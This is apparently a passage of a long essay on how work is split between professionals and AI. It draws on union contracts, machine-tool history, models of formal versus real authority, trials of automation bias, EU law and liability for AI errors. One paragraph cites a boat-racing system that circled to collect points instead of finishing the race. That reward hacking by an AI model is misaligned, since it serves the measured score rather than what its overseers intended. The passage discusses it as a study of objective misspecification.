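The professionals gave up this work with little resistance, but defended the work they kept more firmly. "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer," said an innovation manager at one law firm. A law firm partner spoke of a professional judgement call "that no machine can ever do". Faulconbridge and colleagues argue that the concession strengthened the professionals' claim to the remaining work, because calling the early work clerical made the rest look more professional.

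The firms then used AI to expand. An accountant who could check every transaction instead of a sample could also advise the client on how to run its accounts department. A law firm could review decades of a client's supplier contracts, which would have cost too much by hand, and recommend which ones to renegotiate. The firms needed technologists to set up and run the AI systems for this work. Technologists began to attend client meetings that had been open only to qualified professionals, and some firms changed their rules so that technologists could become partners or take part in partners' decisions. Moving the line between people and AI had also changed who held power among the people.

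A defender of the capability view could accept nearly all of this. The professionals gave up the work that software did faster and more accurately and kept the work it couldn't do. When the partner said that no machine could make the judgement call, he may have been protecting his income, but he was also right about the machines he had. Faulconbridge and colleagues chose firms that were relatively advanced in using AI. That choice suits a study of how professionals respond to AI, but it doesn't show how they would treat a machine that could do the work they kept.

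Generative AI provides a harder test. In *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) point out that the newer systems seem able to do the interpreting and advising that professionals had based their claim on. The systems are also easy enough to use that a client can ask for legal advice without a lawyer. The paper is a research agenda and mostly sets out questions, such as how professionals will claim expertise when a machine can produce the document and how juniors will learn. The researchers warn against predicting effects from the technology alone, because national rules and the way firms organise themselves also matter. If law firms keep the final judgement even where a system gives equally good advice, boundary work will be the better explanation. If they give it up as easily as they gave up document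 review, then the partner was only describing the software of 2019.

### Who chooses the machine

The historian David Noble went further in *Forces of Production* (1984), arguing that managers' and engineers' desire for control had shaped the machine itself.

His case was the automation of machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate them. With record-playback, which General Electric developed in the 1940s, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, then the machine replayed the tape to make more parts. With numerical control, someone in an office worked out the tool's path from a drawing and encoded it as numbers for the machine to follow. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated numerical control in 1952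 with money from the US Air Force, which then paid for more than a hundred such machines in its contractors' factories.

Record-playback and numerical control both automate the cutting, but they leave the planning with different people. A recorded tape contains the machinist's judgement about speed, depth and order, while a numerical program contains the programmer's. Noble argued that record-playback lost largely for this reason. Managers who faced strong unions wanted to move decisions about method and pace off the shop floor, engineers preferred a system they could specify completely in mathematics, and Air Force money shielded both groups from the cost of their preference.

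Critics have replied that numerical control better met the Air Force's needs. New aircraft had parts with complicated curved surfaces, and a machinist couldn't cut the first one by hand accurately enough for the recording to be useful. A program could describe any surface someone could calculate. It was also easier to correct, since changing one cut in a recording might mean making the part again. Managers may have wanted more control, as Noble's documents suggest, but that didn't decide the outcome if numerical control would have been adopted anyway.

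They didn't get all the control they wanted, either. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed skilled people at the machine to notice and step in. Noble reported much of this himself.

The critics seem to be right about curved aircraft parts. It is harder to tell whether they are right about the simpler parts that most workshops made, because public money funded the development of only one of the two methods. Recording a skilled worker's movements did work for other tasks. Manufacturers later programmed painting and welding robots in much the same way, by leading the arm through the job.

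In 1983 Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and colleagues compared British and West German factories that all used computer-controlled machine tools, so their findings don't depend on which kind of machine was better. The German firms more often let operators program the machines, while the British firms tended to give programming to a separate office. German operators had usually had a more thorough apprenticeship, so part of the explanation is the operators' skill, rather than the machines' capability, and a national training system had produced that skill.

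### Bargaining over AI

Unions can use contracts to set limits on AI's role. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, reached a deal with the Hollywood studios that ended a strike of 148 days, by the count of the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The contract restricts AI but does not ban it, although one news site headlined its report of the terms *A.I. Banned*. AI cannot count as a writer, and text it generates cannot count as source material. A studio can't make a writer use AI, and it must tell the writer when material it hands over came from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees.

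The rule on source material protects writers' pay and credit. Writers who adapt someone else's story can receive less of both than writers who start from nothing, so without the rule a studio could generate a rough story, hire a writer to "adapt" it and pay less. The studio may still generate the story under the rule, but the writer gets the same credit and pay as if it hadn't. The contract therefore settles who counts as the author without specifying how much of the text comes from a machine.

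AI improved greatly over the next three years, but these terms hardly changed. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (Minimum Basic Agreement), the new contract keeps all the 2023 protections and runs until May 2030. It also requires studios to notify the Guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but the summary mentions no right to refuse. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*.

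AI was not the main subject of the 2026 talks. The Guild's health fund was short of money, and the *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three to get larger contributions to it. The studios had wanted five years. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that Hollywood's actors also took four years, in a deal that their leaders say protects them against AI-generated performers. If the time horizon for METR's largely software-based tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 13 times before the writers' contract expired. That trend may not carry over to scripts, but if AI improves at them even a fraction as much and the line stays where it is, then the line does not simply follow capability.

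The unchanged terms don't prove that the Guild forced them on the studios. Perhaps the studios could have had them removed but didn't think it worth a fight, because AI still wrote poor scripts or because audiences and actors preferred a human writer. We can't tell from a contract what either side would have done without it.

The dispute at the news organisation Politico shows more clearly how a contract changed what an employer did, because management introduced the AI before the union enforced the contract. Politico's contract with the journalists' union, the PEN Guild, required 60 days' notice of new AI tools, a chance to bargain over them and human oversight of what they produced. In 2024 Politico launched two products without meeting these conditions, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One published live summaries of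 the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for subscribers to the company's professional service. The union filed grievances, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. Politico has since agreed to close both products, according to the union's announcement, *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The AI tool's errors contributed to the dispute. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* describes how it mixed up politicians and made other mistakes that editors didn't catch. A more accurate tool might have led to fewer complaints, and perhaps to no case at all. But launching even a perfect tool without 60 days' notice would still have broken the notice clause.

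The clause doesn't ban AI from the newsroom, either. If Politico had given notice, bargained and assigned an editor to check the summaries, it might have been able to keep them. The journalists won a say in where the line between human and AI work goes, and they could use it to accept more AI as easily as less.

### Whether competition removes the difference

All this variation might be temporary. Barley observed the hospitals for less than a year, and the AI contracts are only a few years old. If one division of work is cheaper and just as good, competition should eventually spread it. On this view, capability determines the eventual division of work, and institutions only delay it.

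Flying an airliner isn't knowledge work, but it offers a longer history for testing this because crews have shared their work with automatic systems for decades. The cockpit once held a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From the late 1940s, US rules required a flight engineer on airliners above a set weight. In the 1960s the regulator replaced the weight limit with an assessment of cockpit workload, and in 1967 it approved the Boeing 737 for a crew of two.

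For more than a decade, United Airlines flew the 737 with three crew members in the cockpit, while Southwest flew it with two. The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted three. The aircraft was the same and the regulator allowed both arrangements, so the difference came from what each airline had agreed with its pilots. This is a clear example of the first premise.

In 1981, with Boeing's 757 and 767 on the way and the pilots' union threatening to strike over crew size, President Reagan appointed a task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration. It concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely without a third crew member. The union accepted the result. Boeing had already begun building some 767s with a flight engineer's station, and it converted them for two pilots. The Australian airline Ansett still took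 its 767s with three cockpit seats because of an agreement with its unions, but hardly any other airline did, and the flight engineer's job disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

Both sides can cite this case. The task force asked a question about capability, whether two people and the aircraft's systems could do the work safely, and its answer settled crew size almost everywhere. But the same question had come up with the 737 about 14 years earlier. Competition had grown fiercer after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, yet it hadn't driven the airlines with three-person crews out of business. Settling the question took a body whose answer the union would accept.

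Such a difference can last partly because it may not cost much. If a third crew member adds $200 to the cost of a flight with 100 passengers, that is $2 a ticket, which few passengers would notice. The cost difference can be far larger with AI, as with the $400 calculation that a machine does for $5, so an arrangement that reserves the whole calculation for people should come under pressure sooner. A rule that requires only a short review may last as long as the third seat did, or longer.

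The line in the cockpit also stopped moving. More than forty years after the task force, US airlines still have to put at least two pilots on every flight, although automation has improved a great deal. Defenders of the capability view can explain this too, since a second pilot catches mistakes and can land the plane if the first falls ill, and no one has yet shown that a machine does both as safely. But the rule applies to every airline, so none can test this by selling cheaper tickets on flights with one pilot.

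Competition can remove differences in where the line between human and AI work falls only if some firms are free to use the cheaper method. Politico's rivals can publish automatic summaries, so its journalists' line is vulnerable, and they may have to show that readers will pay for the human version. The Writers Guild contract covers all the major studios, so none can undercut the others by counting an AI as a writer. But the studios also compete with producers outside the agreement, in other countries and online, and the line may weaken if those producers take enough of the audience. A licensing law leaves even less room for such competition, because a firm that lets a machine do work reserved for licensed people is breaking the law.

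## Formal authority and real authority

A law that reserves a decision for people determines who has the right to make it, but not whose judgement the outcome will depend on, because the person with that right may simply accept whatever a colleague or a machine proposes.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a sensible boss might do this. It traces the gap between formal and real authority to information. A boss can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows far more about the options than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will probably do worse by choosing for herself. She therefore approves his proposal, and he has real authority without formal authority.

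Anything that stops the boss from informing herself has the same effect. She may have too many people to supervise or too little time before the decision is due. Aghion and Tirole mention external examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished, when they usually have to accept it. Some bosses give up formal authority on purpose, because a subordinate who knows that nobody can overrule him has more reason to investigate the options, although he will sometimes choose what suits him rather than her.

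Overload can separate formal authority from real authority even without AI. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review as many as 30,000 such requests a year. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. The court had all the formal authority in those cases, but the debt buyer's paperwork determined the result.

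AI can overload reviewers by producing work faster than they can read it, as it already does with code. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats this as a question about span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise, and asks how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

### A model with an AI in it

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the theory to a firm with both a worker and an AI system. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has to put effort into her own research, whereas in the newer model the AI does it for her with no extra effort on her part.

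Suppose an engineering firm is choosing a floor design for an office building. Most of the candidate designs would lose money, so choosing none is better than choosing blindly. The best design for the firm earns it B. The engineer's favourite is a different design, which he may prefer because it is more interesting to work on, and it is worth b to him. Their interests partly agree. The engineer's favourite earns the firm αB, and the firm's best design is worth βb to the engineer, where α and β are above 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, the engineer's favourite is as good for the firm as its best design.

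The AI finds the firm's best design with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. The engineer finds his favourite design with probability e, which he can raise by working harder, but the effort lowers his utility by g(e). Before either starts, the firm decides whose choice will prevail. Giving the AI authority means only that the firm commits to using the AI's choice whenever there is one, so the law doesn't have to recognise the AI as a decision-maker.

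If the engineer has authority, he picks his favourite when he has found it and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. If the AI has authority, the firm builds the AI's design when there is one and otherwise accepts the engineer's. The expected payoffs are:

| | Firm | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer decides | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| AI decides | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

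The engineer works harder until a little more effort costs him as much as it gains him. When he decides, finding his favourite gets him b instead of the Eβb he could expect from relying on the AI, so the gain is (1 − Eβ)b. When the AI decides, his discovery matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. He therefore chooses his effort so that:

- (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) if he decides
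- (1 − E)b = g′(e) if the AI decides

Here g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. Because β is at most 1, the first gain is at least as large as the second, so the engineer never works harder under the AI's authority than under his own. He also works less as the AI improves, whoever has authority, and Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

For example, suppose the cost of effort is e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and let B = b = 1, β = 0.5 and E = 0.3. The engineer's effort is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if he decides, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the AI does.

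If the engineer's interests are close to the firm's, with α at 0.9, the firm gets 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.81 by letting him decide. It gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.741 by letting the AI decide, so the engineer should have authority.

If α is only 0.6, the firm gets 0.555 when the engineer has authority and 0.594 when the AI has it. The AI should now have authority, although neither the AI nor the engineer's effort has changed. The same is true whenever α is below about 0.71.

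In general, when α is greater than E, the AI should decide if (1 − E)/(1 − E/α) is at least as large as the engineer's effort under his own authority divided by his effort under the AI's. With the numbers above, that ratio of efforts is 1.21. The left side is 1.05 when α is 0.9 and 1.4 when α is 0.6. (Athey and colleagues' working paper also gives a shorter formula for cost functions like this one, but the ratio of efforts appears to be upside down in it. It would give the AI authority in both cases.)

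This makes the institutional argument precise, because α depends on how the firm is run and is not a property of the machine. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can bring her subordinates' interests closer to hers through recruitment, training, career paths and rules about what subordinates may choose. Two firms that do these things differently could buy the same AI and rationally give it different amounts of authority.

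Capability still matters, because in the firm where α is 0.9, the AI should take over the decision once E reaches 0.875. Real authority shifts well before that, even if the firm's rules continue to give the engineer every decision. With the engineer in charge and E at 0.3, the AI's design goes ahead only when he finds nothing and the AI finds something, which happens 4.5% of the time. If E rises to 0.9, his effort falls to 0.55 and the AI's design goes ahead 40.5% of the time.

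The AI can also have formal authority while the engineer's design goes ahead more often. When E is 0.3, the AI's design goes ahead 30% of the time, and the engineer's goes ahead 49% of the time because the AI often finds nothing.

### Why a firm might want a worse AI

In this example, a better AI can leave the firm worse off. The table shows the firm's payoff as the AI improves, with everything else held constant.

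| AI's chance of success (E) | α = 0.9, engineer decides | α = 0.9, AI decides | α = 0.6, engineer decides | α = 0.6, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| 0.6 | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.600 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.735 | 0.906 |

When E is 0.3, both firms would do better without the AI, because it succeeds too rarely to make up for the effort it discourages. The firm where α is 0.6 gains if the AI succeeds more than a third of the time, but the firm where α is 0.9 gains only if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

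Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may deliberately use an AI that is less reliable than the best available. It may even want an "antagonistic AI", their term for one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid having to accept them.

The example's result depends most on how good the engineer is on his own. With this cost function and no AI, he finds his favourite design every time. If b is halved to 0.5, he finds it only half the time alone, and the same AI with E at 0.3 raises the α = 0.9 firm's payoff from 0.45 to 0.555. A firm whose staff are already excellent and highly motivated has reason to worry about a mediocre AI, but most other firms may benefit from it. The model leaves out other ways to keep people working, such as paying them for catching errors.

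Athey and colleagues also mostly assume that when the AI succeeds, it picks what is best for the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that mistakes in specifying an AI's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", much as no contract covers every contingency. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that with an AI agent, the firm has to spell out those reasons in advance, in a form it can later inspect.

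The AI's vendor may also have some of the real authority, because the vendor's training limits what the system will recommend. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, changing the context to provide legitimate reasons to switch options. After alignment training, which fits a model to its developer's chosen values, a version of Meta's Llama was much less able to switch than before. A firm that uses a commercial model can change its prompts and procedures, but it can't undo the vendor's training.

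*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that a firm continuously adjust an AI's authority as it gathers evidence about the AI's performance. This works only if someone can still tell when the AI is wrong.

### Whether reviewers really decide

How often people accept an AI's advice is weak evidence of who is deciding. A doctor who agrees with 95% of a system's diagnoses may have checked them all and found 95% right, or she may have checked none. The difference shows up only in the other 5%. Researchers therefore use cases where they know the right answer, and often plant wrong advice.

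In an earlier study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it.

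In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone, so that he could check their judgments against the applicants' test scores. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

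The recruiters' effort changed as the theory predicts. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application and followed its advice 53% of the time. Those with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds and followed it 74% of the time.

There is only thin evidence for the popular claim that the worse AI led to better decisions. Recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The worse AI's advantage was clearer only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and even that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

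Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, found that recruiters with real authority over their decisions made worse ones than if they had always followed the AI. One group had an AI whose recommendations were right 85% of the time. Using their own judgement, they were right 74% of the time, barely above the 72% of recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with a near-perfect AI rejected about 15% of its advice and were right only about 85% of the time.

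Doctors show a milder version of this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks, and the gains were larger in tasks that involved creating content.

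A reviewer can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Recent trials with language models have mostly studied the first error.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they were planted, the loss in those cases was about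 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Reviewers can catch more AI errors with help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But each rating was the average of three other language models' judgements. The doctors caught more errors partly because these ratings directed their attention, which improves the decision but also gives those models some of the real authority.

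In other studies, reviewers rarely accepted the AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Nobody had planted these errors, and the pathologists may have got some of the other cases wrong anyway. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification themselves before seeing any advice. Each group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in no more than 9% of cases. Committing to an answer first may have helped them resist wrong advice.

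The Los Angeles court project is the best example of review that worked. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the passage or table in the case file that supports its recommendation. They then compared how 66 law students reviewed cases with and without it. Students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant. The gains were largest when the answer took a lot of searching to find, with up to 62% fewer errors.

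How hard the AI's output was to check probably explains a good part of the difference between these studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. The court assistant made checking easy by showing the reviewer the evidence. An explanation of the AI's reasoning doesn't do that. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not remove the harm that biased advice did to doctors' accuracy.

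But the law students had more time than court staff do. An attorney with four minutes for a case might check the highlighted passage and never look for the page that contradicts it.

### What the law counts as a decision

Courts and legislatures have begun to ask whether a person's approval is more than nominal. The leading case in Europe concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain her score, it cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information.

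EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it supplied a number and the bank decided what to do with it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The bank would have to explain the score without knowing how it worked, while the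 agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked for real authority and found it in the score. It didn't define "strongly", and the experiments suggest that strong reliance will be hard to measure. A lender whose decisions match the score 95% of the time may be rubber-stamping it or checking it carefully and usually agreeing. Lenders could also respond to the ruling by adding a reviewer who changes very little.

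Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to make human reviewers of "high-risk" AI systems effective. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

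These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The trials give reasons to doubt that awareness and the power to override will be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could override the AI, but doing so mostly made the results worse.

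Ben Green made a broader case against such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Worse, he thought, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because the presence of a reviewer reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to someone with little control. He proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

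Johann Laux replied in 2024 that lawmakers can design oversight assuming that overseers will sometimes fail. He called this "institutionalised distrust". Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide some matters collectively, and people could challenge the results in court. Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but keeps human overseers and lets other people check them.

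Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. A loan officer can listen to an applicant whose low score comes from a debt that was never hers. If the officer has four minutes and no power to change the outcome, Green's objection still applies, but to the officer's working conditions rather than to having an officer.

Worledge and colleagues also provide some of the evidence Green wants, since they tested people using the court assistant rather than the assistant alone. Such evidence is hard to keep up to date. A trial of reviewers working with one model may be a poor guide to how they will work with its successor, especially if the successor makes fewer mistakes and the reviewers become less careful.

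An organisation could keep testing its reviewers by slipping known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar, projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. Article 14 doesn't require such tests. A bank or hospital that ran them would know how much of the decision its reviewers were really making, and would find out if that share fell.

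## Responsibility, accountability and liability

Even when nobody can say who really made a decision, most rules about AI in professional work name a person who must answer for it. The usual argument for this is short:

1. Someone must answer for any output that other people rely on.
2. Only someone open to blame or punishment can answer.
3. AI systems are not open to blame or punishment.
4. So a human must answer for what an AI system produces.

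The argument leaves out companies. A company isn't a human, but courts can fine it, customers can sue it and governments can dissolve it. These threats work because a company has money that the people who run it don't want to lose. So the argument shows at most that a person or an organisation must be answerable. A profession that insists on a named individual needs a further reason, such as that a large firm may treat a fine as a routine expense, while an individual can't treat the loss of her licence that way.

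Perhaps nobody has to take the blame for a mistake, since its cost can be covered without proving fault. A manufacturer that is strictly liable for a defective product must pay for the injury even if it took reasonable care. A fire insurer pays for fires it didn't cause. In New Zealand, a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries since 1974, and in exchange they generally can't sue whoever caused them. But paying compensation doesn't show what went wrong or stop a careless person from doing it again, and New Zealand still has a tribunal that disciplines doctors.

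Developers can retrain or withdraw a model after a mistake, which may prevent the next one. This is more like repair than punishment, since the model has no money, licence or career to lose. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" with a duty to compensate for the damage they cause. A robot could then pay from a fund, but its makers or owners would have to supply the money, and they could buy insurance without creating a new kind of legal person.

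The argument is most convincing about responsibility, because blaming a language model seems pointless. It is less convincing about accountability, since an organisation can explain itself to a regulator, and least convincing about liability, which only requires someone who can pay.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if we believe they could have known what it would do and controlled it. With an ordinary machine, we can blame the manufacturer for a defect and the operator for misuse. But if a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous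 weapons and concluded that using them would be wrong.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, replies that the gap is "a mirage". She argues that language models learn by maximising a single score, so they will trade any value they have for enough of another. To be responsible, a system must be able to treat some things as forbidden and stop. Language models can't do this, so in her view all responsibility stays with people. Designers answer for how the system works, organisations for how they deploy it, and operators for checking what it produces.

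Even if Sarma is right about language models, her conclusion doesn't follow. Matthias claimed that no human had enough control to be responsible, not that the machine was responsible, so showing that the machine can't take the blame leaves open whether anyone else fairly can. Sarma herself describes how people lose that control. When managers give reviewers more output and less time, she writes, the reviewers tick boxes instead of judging the work, until accountability becomes "structurally impossible". Her best answer may be that the blame then moves to the managers who set the quotas.

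A simpler reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. The owner of a dog that bites doesn't know whom it will bite next. Lawyers can't predict which case ChatGPT will invent, but since 2023 they have all had reason to know that it might invent one. They can also look up any case it cites, so this kind of mistake leaves no responsibility gap.

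A gap in responsibility remains when an AI makes a kind of mistake that nobody had reason to expect and that a sensible check would have missed. The same gap exists without AI, as when a patient dies after a surgeon has done everything right, and we call it bad luck. AI would make the problem worse if such mistakes became common, or if organisations chose systems that no one understands to make blame hard to assign, though we could then blame the organisations for that choice.

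### Moral crumple zones

Courts and employers may also be too quick to blame a person who had little control over an automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

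The driver had been looking at her phone, so she was at least partly to blame. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring a machine for hours when she rarely needed to intervene, and people are bad at that. One can therefore object that no one else was prosecuted.

The same thing could happen to a court attorney who has four minutes for each file. He could have found the error in any one file, but not the errors in all of them. Blaming him for an error he missed seems unfair unless he could have refused the workload, or at least complained about it to someone who would listen.

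Some people would defend holding workers responsible because it makes them more careful. This works only if they can act differently. If they can't slow down, punishing them only affects who wants the job.

But responsibility can also create authority. When an employer needs a signature that only a few licensed people can give, it can't easily replace those who refuse to sign. They also have good reason to demand time to check the work, because they know a bad signature could end their careers. An engineer who controls her own seal has this bargaining power, but a contract worker who reviews AI output for an hourly wage doesn't. The employer can easily replace him, so making him sign mostly protects the employer.

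### How liability changes checking

Suppose an AI drafts a document that has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $50,000. A $200 check lowers the chance to 0.2%, which cuts the expected loss from $1,000 to $100, a saving of $900. A signer who bears the whole loss will pay for the check, but one who bears only a tenth of it saves just $90 and will skip the check, although skipping it makes everyone together $700 worse off on average.

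The check is worthwhile for the signer only if he bears at least 22% of the loss (200/900). He could bear less because a contract caps his liability, an insurer pays, he doesn't have $50,000, or the victim never finds out.

Sharing liability can weaken each person's incentive to check a document. Suppose five people sign it and split any loss equally, and a $200 check would save them $900 in total, or $180 each. None of them has a financial reason to spend $200 on the check, even though the group would gain. This is a problem for proposals that divide liability among everyone who contributed to an AI output. A court can avoid it by making each person liable for the full amount, or by putting most of the loss on whoever can prevent the error most easily. For an invented legal citation, that is plainly the lawyer, who can look it up in a minute or two.

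A signer will check the AI's output even if he is liable only for negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if he skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it prevents. Here the check costs $200 and prevents $900 of expected loss, so skipping it is negligent. A signer who checks is not negligent, so the victim bears the remaining $100 of expected loss. Under strict liability the signer also checks, but he bears the $100 himself, which gives him a reason to ask whether he should be using the AI for this work at all.

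### Lawyers and invented citations

Law is a good example of how responsibility for AI output is divided because judges have written hundreds of decisions about one easily recognised mistake. A lawyer asks an AI system for cases that support an argument, the system invents some, and the lawyer cites them in a court filing.

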